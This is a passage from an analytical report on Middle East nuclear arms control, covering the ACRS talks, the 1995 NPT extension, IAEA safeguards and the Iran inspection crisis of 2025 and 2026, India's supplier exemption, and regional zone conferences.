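Israel considered ACRS the riskiest of the five groups and joined under American pressure. It had wanted to call the group "regional security and arms control", which would have put its own priority first. Egypt came to discuss disarmament, and at the first meeting it presented a plan that began with voluntary CBMs, then moved to binding and reciprocal ones, and ended with Israeli nuclear disarmament. On paper this was also a step-by-step approach, so the two governments were closer than they later seemed. But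 Egypt wanted to settle the final goal early, whereas Israel wanted to leave it until after peace.

In the early sessions, American, Russian and European experts largely explained what they had learned from Cold War arms control. Most of the delegations had never negotiated arms control. Two Israeli interviewees said their side had exaggerated its need to learn in order to delay discussion of nuclear weapons. Two others denied this, and one of them recalled how hard the delegation had worked to master the subject. Some members of the delegation may have exaggerated while others did not.

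In November 1993 the participants divided the work into two "baskets". Military officers did most of the work in the operational basket, drafting practical CBMs that included advance notice of military exercises, exchanges of military information, rules to prevent incidents at sea, cooperation on search and rescue, and a communications network for use in a crisis. They concluded five agreements, by one Israeli's account, but none took effect.

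Confidence-building measures had worked between the United States and the Soviet Union when neither trusted the other, and such measures carried almost no political risk for either government. In the Middle East, some Arab governments still did not recognise Israel, and a hotline or a joint rescue exercise would have looked to their publics like normal relations. Agreeing to one was therefore politically risky for them, at least while the Palestinians had no settlement.

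Israel tried to offset this drawback by finding each smaller state a role that brought it prestige, such as hosting a regional centre. This helped, but it created rivalries. Egypt wanted the communications centre in Cairo, and the heads of the Egyptian and Jordanian delegations clashed over Egypt's opposition to a crisis centre in Amman.

The conceptual basket dealt with the political questions, including the region's boundaries and the long-term aims of arms control. Each government wrote a paper on the threats it faced. Israeli delegates were struck that some Arab papers did not mention Israel and that a few resembled Israel's own. Egypt, the only Arab participant that had a peace treaty with Israel when the talks began, was Israel's main opponent there.

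By the sixth full meeting, in Tunis in December 1994, the participants had agreed on all of a declaration of principles except the passage on the zone. Egypt wanted a commitment that all states in the region would join the NPT, which in practice meant Israel, and Israel refused. Egypt's chief delegate, Nabil Fahmy, left the meeting. The operational group still met in Antalya, Turkey, in April 1995, but ACRS never held another full meeting.

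### Why the talks stopped

Most Egyptian interviewees said ACRS failed because Israel would not discuss its nuclear weapons. They thought Egypt had already compromised by agreeing to discuss CBMs and other weapons first, and had received nothing in return. Israelis said Egypt found each of their offers insufficient and blocked CBMs that other Arab states wanted. These accounts differ mostly over who was to blame. In both, Egypt would not let the smaller measures continue without a nuclear commitment that Israel refused to give.

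Many other Arab interviewees blamed the stalled peace talks, especially those between Israel and the Palestinians. Most Israelis also mentioned the assassination of their prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, in November 1995 and Benjamin Netanyahu's election the following May. These events came well after the meeting in Tunis, so they can explain why nobody revived ACRS but not why it broke down. The working group on water continued after the peace talks had collapsed, which suggests that the nuclear dispute harmed ACRS independently of the talks.

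Some Israelis suspected that Egypt had wanted a crisis. They thought its foreign minister, Amr Moussa, was preparing for the 1995 NPT conference and resented Arab governments that dealt with Israel without going through Cairo. The timing fits, and Egypt soon used the conference to press its case. But Egypt was also impatient because it had ratified the NPT in 1981 expecting that Israel might follow, and thirteen years later it was hearing that further Arab goodwill would help persuade Israel.

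ACRS did produce some confidence. Jordanian officials who took part also negotiated their country's peace treaty with Israel, signed in October 1994, and one Israeli thought the trust they had built shortened those talks. The head of the Saudi delegation, which had long kept its distance, had coffee with his Israeli counterpart in Tunis. Interviewees disagreed about how long the benefits lasted. The contacts made bilateral relations easier, but they did not bring Israel and Egypt closer on the nuclear question.

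The participants negotiated on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Some Arab governments also insisted that the CBMs remain voluntary until the larger issues were settled. This protected Egypt's leverage, but it meant that disagreement over the hardest question also blocked rules for ships at sea. An agreement to put each measure into effect as soon as it was ready might have saved some of them.

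### The bargain over the NPT in 1995

The NPT entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. The United States wanted to make it permanent, preferably by consensus. Egypt's foreign ministry opposed this because it would also make the treaty's unequal obligations permanent and leave no further deadline at which to complain.

On 23 February 1995, two months before the conference, Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, proposed to Egypt that Israel would work towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons two years after all the states of the region had signed peace treaties, and would consider joining agreements such as the NPT. This was the first time Israel had attached a number of years to its promise. But the two years would start only after the last state had made peace, so Iran or Iraq could have postponed the date indefinitely.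 One Israeli interviewee said the idea was never fully worked out.

Egypt could not stop the NPT's extension. South Africa broke with other non-aligned states to support it, and the United States pressured Mubarak. But Egypt could still prevent a consensus, and it used that threat to obtain a resolution on the Middle East. The first Arab draft named every state in the region without full-scope safeguards. Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which had not yet joined the NPT, objected to being named, and the United States objected to singling out Israel.

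Egypt would not sponsor a text that did not name Israel, so it suggested that the United States, Britain and Russia, the three governments that hold the treaty's official documents, sponsor it instead. An Egyptian interviewee thought this would give the resolution more weight, because its sponsors would be responsible for carrying it out. The conference adopted it on 11 May 1995, along with the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely.

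The resolution left open whether disarmament or peace should come first. It endorsed the peace process as a contribution to a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but also called on all states in the region outside the NPT to join as soon as possible and accept full-scope safeguards. Israel was not a party to the treaty, so it had no part in the decision and no duty to follow it. The three remaining Arab states joined by 1997, leaving Israel as the only state in the region outside the treaty.

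Egypt again gave up its threat in return for a promise. It may have had no better option, since it could not have prevented the extension. But the extension took effect at once, while the zone still depended on Israel's consent. The sponsors could not secure that consent without pressuring Israel in a way Washington had long avoided. Later arguments over the zone in NPT meetings have largely been about this unfulfilled promise.

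### South Africa and the order of disarmament

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, so its case is a direct test of Israel's claim that states disarm after threats recede.

South Africa disarmed after its security had begun to improve. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement under which Cuban troops would leave Angola and Namibia would become independent. The Soviet Union was also withdrawing from conflicts in the region. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to end the weapons programme. By then South Africa had built six nuclear devices. It dismantled them in secret, joined the NPT in July 1991 and accepted full-scope safeguards that September. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons in March 1993 and cited the improved security situation among his reasons for giving them up.

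South Africa's external dangers declined first, then it disarmed, and then it joined the NPT. Its neighbours had not used nuclear CBMs to persuade it to disarm, since it had never officially admitted to having the weapons. A demand that it join the NPT before anything else improved would not have fitted that order either.

But South Africa's white minority government also had reasons besides security to disarm. It was ending apartheid and wanted to escape sanctions and diplomatic isolation. It probably also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress, which it thought might soon take power. Those who want participation to come first can therefore argue that years of outside pressure made disarmament more attractive. We can't tell from the timing how much this pressure or the reduced threat contributed, because both were present when de Klerk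 made his decision.

The comparison with Israel is also weak because South Africa did not face the kind of threat that matters most to Israelis, a neighbour with a large missile force and an advanced nuclear programme whose leaders call for Israel's destruction. Much of the hostility towards South Africa was a response to apartheid, which the South African government could end. The case makes it plausible that a nuclear-armed state needs the threat against it to fall before it disarms, but gives little reason to think that a reduced threat is enough.

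### Proposals for a middle course

One way to avoid the dispute is for Arab states to recognise Israel at the same time as Israel accepts nuclear restraint. In November 1981 the Reagan administration considered linking Israel's accession to the NPT with Arab acceptance of UN Security Council resolutions 242 and 338, the basis for exchanging occupied land for peace. Officials in Israel concluded that a zone could not advance before substantial progress towards peace. The exchange would also have been hard to balance, because a government can withdraw recognition much faster than another can rebuild a nuclear arsenal.

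The two sides are closer on who should carry out inspections. Israeli interviewees wanted Middle Eastern states to inspect one another directly because they did not trust the IAEA to catch cheating. When Arab officials drafted a zone treaty after ACRS, they also chose a regional organisation with mutual inspections. The Argentine and Brazilian agency, ABACC, is a working model, although Israel would have far more to reveal than most of its neighbours. Agreeing on who should inspect could save time later, but Israel would still have to decide when to admit inspectors.

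Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, has proposed a smaller first step, a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear tests. Some American interviewees also suggested a regional test ban. The region's states would give up nuclear explosions without yet having to disarm or accept full-scope safeguards. Egypt, Iran and Israel have already signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but none has ratified it.

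A regional nuclear test ban would be relatively easy for Israel, since it already promised the United States in 1969 not to test. The ban would make that private promise a public obligation to its neighbours. It would also be one of the few nuclear obligations to apply equally to Israel, Iran and the Arab states, which would answer a small part of the Arab complaint. The test-ban treaty's existing monitoring stations could detect violations, though the region would need its own arrangement for on-site inspections.

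Israel would give up so little by taking the step that its neighbours would learn little about its intentions. A test ban also would not reliably stop a new nuclear power from emerging, since a simple uranium bomb may not need a test. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

Egypt would probably be the harder government to persuade. Ratifying the test-ban treaty would mean abandoning its policy of withholding new commitments until Israel moves, in return for a promise that Israel has in effect already made. Egyptian diplomats could fairly suspect a repeat of 1981 and 1995. The United States has not helped. According to one Israeli interviewee, the Clinton administration asked Israel to ratify the treaty, but its successor told Israel not to because Washington no longer planned to ratify it. If Egypt, Iran and Israel all ratified on the same day, none would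 have to go first, and a failed attempt would leave each roughly where it is now.

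## Whether membership reassures and whether engagement rewards staying out

Egypt wants Israel to accept full-scope safeguards before the region does much else. Like any argument for putting participation first, this demand assumes that such safeguards make a state's neighbours more confident, and that engaging with a state outside the regime removes its reason to join. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran are hard cases for the first assumption because they all hid nuclear work while belonging to the NPT. India is the main case for the second because it has bought nuclear fuel abroad since 2008 without joining.

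### Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and Syria

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to count the reactor fuel, and the count was correct. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site, but the inspectors could go only to agreed points in the buildings Iraq had declared. They learned about the programme in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them the right to search anywhere.

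One episode counts in favour of the old inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to make a single bomb from its safeguarded fuel, some of it highly enriched, before anyone noticed. Inspectors found the fuel still in place that November, and the bombing of January 1991 ended the attempt. Regular visits had probably helped keep Iraq away from this fuel for years and pushed it towards slower and more expensive methods. But once the government stopped worrying about getting caught, it needed only the months between two inspections.

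In Libya, IAEA inspectors were checking a small research reactor while the government bought centrifuges and a warhead design from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. The inspectors missed these purchases mainly because the old safeguards tracked nuclear material, and centrifuge parts contain none. In October 2003 the American and British governments had a ship carrying such parts diverted to Italy. Libya was already in secret talks with both governments, and that December it admitted the programme and gave it up.

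In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that Syria had never declared to the IAEA. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the ruins and built over them. The inspectors found traces of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria said it was a non-nuclear military site and refused further visits.

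More than 180 countries belong to the NPT as non-nuclear members, and the IAEA's board has formally found only six in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That low rate could reasonably reassure a government in Latin America, but it gives Israel little reassurance because four of the six are in the Middle East.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

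How much a clean inspection report should reassure a neighbour depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a secret programme if there was one. Take some invented numbers. A government thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour has a secret weapons programme. If inspectors would find such a programme only one time in ten, a year without findings should lower the estimate to about 18%:

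(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.18

If inspectors would find a hidden weapons programme six times in ten, a clean report should lower the estimated chance that one exists to about 9%. The inspections in Iraq before 1991 were closer to a weaker kind that would find one less often. They could show that Iraq's declared fuel was where it should be, but its neighbours most needed to know whether Iraq had a hidden programme.

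The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997, largely because of Iraq. A state that adopts it reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. The state also describes every building on a nuclear site, which would have covered the rest of Tuwaitha. It reports where it makes centrifuge parts and, if the agency asks, confirms imports of listed equipment, which might have exposed Libya. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take samples at places the state has not declared. None of the three countries had a protocol while it was hiding its programme.

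The protocol still does not let inspectors go anywhere they like. They normally have to question the state first, and they need some reason to suspect a particular place. A building in the Syrian desert would probably have stayed hidden until an intelligence service pointed it out.

In 2019 the agency had questions about possible undeclared nuclear work at four places in Iran. According to an IAEA (2025) report, inspectors used the protocol to visit three of them, Turquzabad, Varamin and "Marivan", in 2019 and 2020, and found particles of processed uranium at each. The fourth, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, had already undergone "extensive sanitization". Under the old rules, inspectors would have had great difficulty getting into any of these places.

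When the inquiry ended in May 2025, Iran had still not given technically credible explanations for Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian and two of the other sites had belonged to a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* describes the agency's finding that, at Lavisan-Shian in 2003, Iran had at least twice used uranium metal to make explosively driven neutron sources, which can set off the chain reaction in a bomb. Iran replied that its security services had found signs that sabotage had caused the contamination.

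The protocol exposed work that ordinary inspections had missed, but more than fifteen years after the work took place. It also depended on Iran's continuing consent. Iran signed the protocol in 2003, applied it provisionally without ever bringing it into force, and stopped applying it in February 2021. Anyone who wants to use such a protocol to reassure a state's neighbours would therefore do well to ask for ratification.

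Inspectors could also clearly see the highly enriched uranium that came to worry other governments most. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to this level. Iran replied, correctly, that the treaty does not forbid it and that the IAEA was monitoring the stock. Full-scope safeguards give neighbours information about a state's nuclear material, and in Iran's case accurate information made them more afraid.

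### The attacks on Iran's safeguarded sites

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated fully over the undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

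The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes the attempts to get inspectors back into Iran. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections at all declared sites. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA board adopted another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2026 Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, two days after the second round.

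By June 2026 inspectors had returned to only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran has declared, the IAEA judged that the June 2025 attacks had affected seven that held nuclear material, and confirmed that another 13, including Bushehr's three units, were undamaged. It could not visit most of the undamaged facilities either. The declared facilities also include an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose exact location the IAEA does not know. Satellite pictures had shown vehicles coming and going at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA cannot determine from such pictures how much is inside.

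On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a 13 November report in which the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) correctly pointed out that this does not prove a diversion, but that offers little reassurance when the missing information concerns material for ten bombs.

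In its November report, the IAEA also asked Iran for "incremental steps" that would help to create "a confidence-building atmosphere". It was thus recommending CBMs to a state that had accepted full-scope safeguards 52 years earlier. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said two days later that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Iran had now taken the confidence-first position as a member of the treaty.

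### Two readings of the Iranian case

Israel sees Iran as proof that signing the NPT provides little assurance. When the IAEA published its findings in May 2025, Israel said they showed that Iran's programme was not peaceful (Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog*). A year later Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, accused Iran of a "clear violation of its NPT commitments" (JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*). Israel and the United States had already told the IAEA's General Conference in 2023 that a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East would need durable peace and full compliance with the NPT by the region's states (United Nations, *Establishment of a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the region of the Middle East*, 2024).

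The United States, Britain, France and Germany made a narrower case when they proposed reporting Iran to the Security Council. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists five board meetings at which governments had put off reporting Iran to give it time. They said the board's patience had brought no improvement. The statement covers fifteen months in which one of its four sponsors had attacked Iran twice, but it does not mention the bombing.

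Iran believes that membership brought duties and no protection. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board that the attacks had caused the present situation (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In November 2026 another Iranian envoy, Gholamhossein Darzi, complained at the UN that some governments demanded Iran's cooperation with the IAEA but would not condemn the attacks, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA.

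The two sides are partly talking about different failures. The board's finding, which came before the attacks, concerns old secret work and Iran's poor answers about it. Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants until June 2025, when the attacks ended the best source of information about the material that most worried the attackers. A government that expects more raids also has a reason not to tell anyone where its remaining uranium is. But this doesn't explain why Iran kept inspectors out of most of its undamaged facilities, or why it had failed to explain the uranium particles for years before the war.

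The NPT contains no promise that other states will not attack a member. The closest thing to one is a pair of IAEA General Conference resolutions, from 1985 and 1990, which declare that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. They did not prevent attacks on nuclear facilities in 2025. In a statement to the board (IAEA, 2026), Grossi called an attack on any nuclear facility "a no-go, taboo". He had just returned from the United Arab Emirates, where a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant and forced it to use diesel generators. The plant was hit in the war even though the Emirates have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol, and the board has never found them in breach.

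It is uncertain how other governments will interpret the attacks on Iran. North Korea left the NPT, built nuclear weapons and has not been bombed, so a leader deciding whether to join or stay could conclude that nuclear weapons offer more safety than membership. A leader could also notice that nobody has attacked Argentina or Brazil, and conclude that the danger lies in stockpiling uranium enriched to 60% while obstructing inspectors. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure of that year's NPT review conference mainly on a dispute over how to describe Iran's non-compliance.

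Full-scope safeguards can create confidence, as they did between Argentina and Brazil, but signing the agreement is not enough. The state also has to keep letting inspectors in, preferably under a ratified Additional Protocol, and avoid building up material that would frighten its neighbours even under inspection. Israel has some grounds to doubt that its neighbours would do all this. Advocates of participation first tend to assume that joining ends these problems.

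### The 1992 supply rule and India's exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decided in 1992 to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Before then, a member of the group could sell a reactor to a state outside the NPT under item-specific safeguards. The new rule covered reactors, fuel and the other items on the group's main list, and applied to every buyer except the five nuclear-weapon states. NPT members endorsed the same condition for new supply at their 1995 conference. The condition was meant to keep states outside the treaty from getting civilian technology without the inspections that treaty members had accepted.

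On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India. The United States had pushed for this since 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on the outline. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way. The bargain looked like this:

| Subject | What India gave | What India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | IAEA inspection of 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors by 2014 | Eight uninspected reactors, and the right to decide whether future ones are civilian |
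| Additional Protocol | A protocol, in force since 2014 | A much narrower text than other states sign, mainly about exports |
| Nuclear tests | A renewed promise of its voluntary moratorium | The legal freedom to test, since it did not sign the test-ban treaty |
| Weapons material | Support for negotiating a worldwide ban on producing it | Its own production in the meantime |

India kept all its nuclear weapons, but it also promised to match the group's export controls and not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. These export promises probably required little change, since India already had a good export record.

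Critics' most concrete objection is that importing uranium for power reactors lets India use more of its own for bombs. India was short of uranium in the mid-2000s. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country mines 300 tonnes a year and its power reactors need all of it. If it can import 200 tonnes for the reactors under inspection, it can use 200 tonnes of its own for bombs, and inspectors would still correctly report that every imported tonne went into a civilian reactor. India has since bought uranium from Kazakhstan, Russia, Canada and others, so it could do this, but how far it has done so is not public.

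In 2008, most estimates put India's arsenal below 100 warheads. The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026) reports that SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that the arsenal grew from 180 warheads to 190 in a year and that India may have deployed 12 of them. But Pakistan's arsenal grew from a similar size to about 170 over the same period without any exemption. Imported uranium may have made India's expansion easier, but the two rivals were already building warheads and would probably have built many more anyway.

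In October 2026 Pakistan warned again that "discriminatory exemptions" in nuclear cooperation were undermining the non-proliferation regime, especially in South Asia (Sputnik Arabic, 2026). Since 2009 it has also blocked negotiations in Geneva on banning the production of weapons material, arguing that the exemption given to India lets it build up a larger stock. Pakistan had its own reasons to avoid a ban, because it was behind India in plutonium production and wanted to catch up, but the exemption at least gave it a respectable argument.

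Defenders reply that refusing to trade with India had not worked. Major suppliers had restricted sales since its 1974 explosion, and it still tested weapons in 1998. Under the exemption the IAEA gained access to reactors it had never inspected, and India has not tested since, although its moratorium began ten years before the deal. They could add that the exemption did not remove any incentive strong enough to bring India into the NPT, because nobody has explained how India would ever join a treaty that required it to disarm while China and Pakistan kept their weapons.

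That is a good answer on joining, but it ignores the smaller steps India might have taken in return for trade. The suppliers could have asked India to stop producing weapons material or to sign the test-ban treaty. India might have refused, but after September 2008 the suppliers had already given it what it most wanted from them. The United States also had reasons not to insist, since it wanted India as a partner against China.

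The exemption also affected what the other outside states asked for. Israel circulated criteria in 2007 that would have let the suppliers trade with some states outside the NPT, and Pakistan sought a nuclear deal like India's. Neither offered to join the treaty. China then sold Pakistan more reactors, saying that an agreement made before China joined the suppliers' group in 2004 allowed the sales. These responses are the best evidence that engagement can reward staying out. India's decision not to join hardly changed, but other outside states learned that a powerful friend might get them the benefits without membership.

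In 2016 India then applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself. Membership would have given a state outside the NPT a vote on the rules for nuclear trade and a veto over any similar exemption for Pakistan. China objected that new members should belong to the NPT, and India was still outside the group a decade later.

### The India-Pakistan agreement on nuclear installations

In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, agreed verbally in 1985 that neither country would attack the other's nuclear sites. Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, who led Pakistan after Zia, signed a written agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect on 27 January 1991. The agreement did not require either country to join the NPT, admit to having nuclear weapons or let in inspectors.

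India and Pakistan have each promised not to take or support any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other country. The agreement covers power and research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and stores of radioactive material. On 1 January each year, the two governments exchange lists of these installations with their latitude and longitude. The lists are secret, and neither side can check that the other's is complete. After the first exchange in 1992, each reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant.

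An incomplete list is less of a problem here than it would be under safeguards, because a state that leaves a plant out mainly risks losing the agreement's protection for it. Each state has an incentive to declare the sites its rival already knows about and omit the rest. The lists therefore protect known sites reasonably well but are poor evidence of the size of either programme.

The exchange continued after India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On 1 January 2026 they handed over their lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad. India's foreign ministry called this the 35th consecutive exchange (Lokmat News, 2026), and a spokesman for Pakistan's foreign ministry confirmed it (IRIB News, 2026). They also exchanged lists of prisoners that day under a separate agreement.

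It is harder to establish whether both sides kept the promise during the fighting. In a summary of SIPRI's findings, the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) mentions conventional strikes on Pakistani sites that housed components of its nuclear weapons programme. One suspected target was Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha air base. General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, denied that India had aimed at it. In The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he suggests that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may have come down there after failing to find a radar.

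If Chauhan is right, India did not break the agreement, which forbids only deliberate damage. But he has an interest in saying so, and because the lists are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Pakistan had declared the site. The episode also shows a gap in the agreement, since an accidental drone strike on a nuclear store is as dangerous as a deliberate one. Exchanging coordinates helps prevent accidents only if the people programming the drones use them.

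India and Pakistan still do not trust each other after exchanging lists of their nuclear plants thirty-five times, and each country has built well over a hundred warheads since the first exchange. The exchanges were never likely to prevent this, because a hostile government can send a list as easily as a peaceful one. They have at least given both governments a settled rule against attacking each other's nuclear plants, and that rule mostly held during the 1999 Kargil war and the fighting in 2025.

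### Supply, status and accident prevention

Engagement rewards staying out when it gives the outside state something that members had to accept inspection to get. Nuclear supply clearly does this, since India got reactors and fuel while keeping eight reactors closed to inspectors. Suppliers could at least limit the damage from an exemption by making it conditional on a step the buyer would not otherwise take, such as ending its production of weapons material.

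Status works in a similar way when it comes with power over the regime's rules, as it would with a seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A seat at regional talks is a much smaller concession, because the other states can't ask anything of the outside state unless it attends.

Measures to prevent accidents, by contrast, don't weaken the incentive to join the NPT. No state joined to get a hotline or a promise that its reactors would not be bombed, and Iran's experience shows that membership doesn't provide that promise. India and Pakistan therefore had as much reason to join after agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear facilities as they had before. Their agreement also benefits other countries, since fallout from a damaged reactor could cross borders into states that have followed every rule.

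Measures like these may make nuclear weapons a little safer to own, and so easier to keep. But India and Pakistan had refused the NPT for twenty years before their agreement, when each had more to fear from a surprise attack. Fear of a raid on Kahuta led Pakistan to protect its enrichment plant there rather than give up enrichment.

The agreement would also be harder to copy in the Middle East, where the ability to strike nuclear sites has been less evenly matched. India and Pakistan both gained from promising not to attack each other's nuclear plants, because each could do serious damage to the other's. Israel has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. It would have to give up such attacks in return for protection against neighbours that have had much less ability to strike its reactor at Dimona. Iran's missiles may have reduced that difference, but a written promise would still require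 the Israeli and Iranian governments to deal with each other.

Governments can also pass off ordinary nuclear sales as safety measures. The 1992 rule made an exception for sales essential to preventing a radiation hazard at an inspected plant, which sensibly kept accident prevention separate from the penalty for staying out. In 2001 Russia used this exception to ship fuel to India's Tarapur power station. Most other suppliers objected that a reactor running short of fuel is not a safety emergency, but Russia delivered the fuel anyway.

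## Regional forums that met without a key state

India and Pakistan needed only each other to exchange lists of nuclear sites. A Middle East zone needs at least Egypt, Iran and Israel, and diplomats have rarely had all three in the same room. Since 2011 governments have tried, or planned, four kinds of meeting about the zone:

| Forum | Convener | Mandate | Absent | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
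| IAEA Forum, November 2011 | IAEA director general | Learn from zones in other regions | Iran | None, since it took no decisions | A summary by the chair |
| Conference planned for 2012 | UN secretary-general, Britain, Russia and the United States | Discuss a zone free of weapons of mass destruction | It never met; Israel had not agreed to come | Never settled | Postponed indefinitely in November 2012 |
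| Glion and Geneva consultations, 2013–2014 | The Finnish facilitator and the same conveners | Agree on terms for the postponed conference | Iran, after the first round | Consensus | No agreed agenda |
| November Conference, since 2019 | UN secretary-general, at the General Assembly's request | Negotiate a binding treaty | Israel; also the United States, as an observer | Consensus of the region's states | Yearly reports, but no treaty by the end of the 2025 session |

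The missing state has sometimes been a party to the NPT. Iran, which is a party, boycotted or soon left the first and third of these meetings, which Israel attended. Israel boycotts the fourth, which Iran attends. Each country has tended to attend when it thought the meeting could not be used against it.

### The IAEA Forum of 2011

In September 2000 the IAEA's General Conference asked the director general to arrange a forum where Middle Eastern states could learn how other regions had built confidence and set up nuclear-weapon-free zones. It also asked him to work out the agenda with those states, which took most of the next eleven years. The IAEA circulated a proposed agenda in 2004 and was still collecting governments' views on it years later.

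The two-day seminar had no power to decide anything, but its agenda caused a lot of trouble because it raised the main dispute between Israel and Egypt. A programme that opened with how other regions had first settled their conflicts would have supported the order of events Israel wanted, and one that began with the zone treaties would have supported Egypt's.

The agenda they finally agreed on did both. Participants first studied what conditions had been like in other regions before anyone there considered a zone. They then reviewed the agreed principles for zones and the five existing treaties, heard from people who had negotiated and run them, and ended with the Middle East. The programme drew on Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe, which has no zone but has long experience of regional security arrangements.

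Two things had changed by 2011. The NPT's members had scheduled a full conference on the zone for 2012, so a rehearsal had become useful. That September, the Arab states had also decided not to submit their usual IAEA resolution criticising Israel's nuclear capabilities. This was a unilateral gesture of the kind Osgood recommended, and Israel attended the forum two months later. Israel may have attended anyway, since attending placed no obligations on it.

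Iran stayed away to protest against the IAEA, which had published its evidence of possible Iranian weapons work less than two weeks earlier. Iran's absence hardly mattered for most of the agenda, since an Egyptian official could learn from a Brazilian one without an Iranian present. But the last item was the Middle East, and participants discussed the region's security without the state that Israel considered its main threat.

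### Why the 2012 conference never met

At the 2010 NPT review conference, the treaty's members agreed that the UN secretary-general and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution on the Middle East would convene the larger conference in 2012. All the region's states were to attend, on the basis of "arrangements freely arrived at by the States of the region". The plan eventually failed because the members had promised full attendance while leaving each state free to refuse.

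As in 1995, Israel had no vote on the text. Its government called the 2010 document flawed and hypocritical because it urged Israel by name to join the NPT but did not mention Iran. The government also said Israel was not bound by the result. The United States had accepted the text to save the review conference, but senior American officials criticised the reference to Israel almost immediately.

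The conveners did not name a host, Finland, and a facilitator, the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava, until October 2011. He then consulted the region's governments for a year. Preparations went ahead, and in October 2012 the IAEA sent him a background paper on how inspections in a zone might work. Arab governments said they would attend. Iran announced in early November that it would too, which may have been easy to promise if it expected Israel to refuse.

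On 23 November the United States announced that the conference could not take place, citing conditions in the region and the lack of agreement on acceptable terms. It added that it would not support a conference that pressured or isolated any country. Russia wanted a new date by the following April. Arab governments replied that everyone except Israel had been ready to come.

The conveners could have met without Israel, but their mandate was for a conference attended by all states. Without Israel, the region's only nuclear-armed state, a conference on regional disarmament would mostly have produced speeches about Israel. In April 2013 Egypt's delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in Geneva to protest that the conference had not been held. As in 1995, Egypt had supported an agreed text in return for a promise about the zone that others did not keep.

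### The talks in Glion and Geneva

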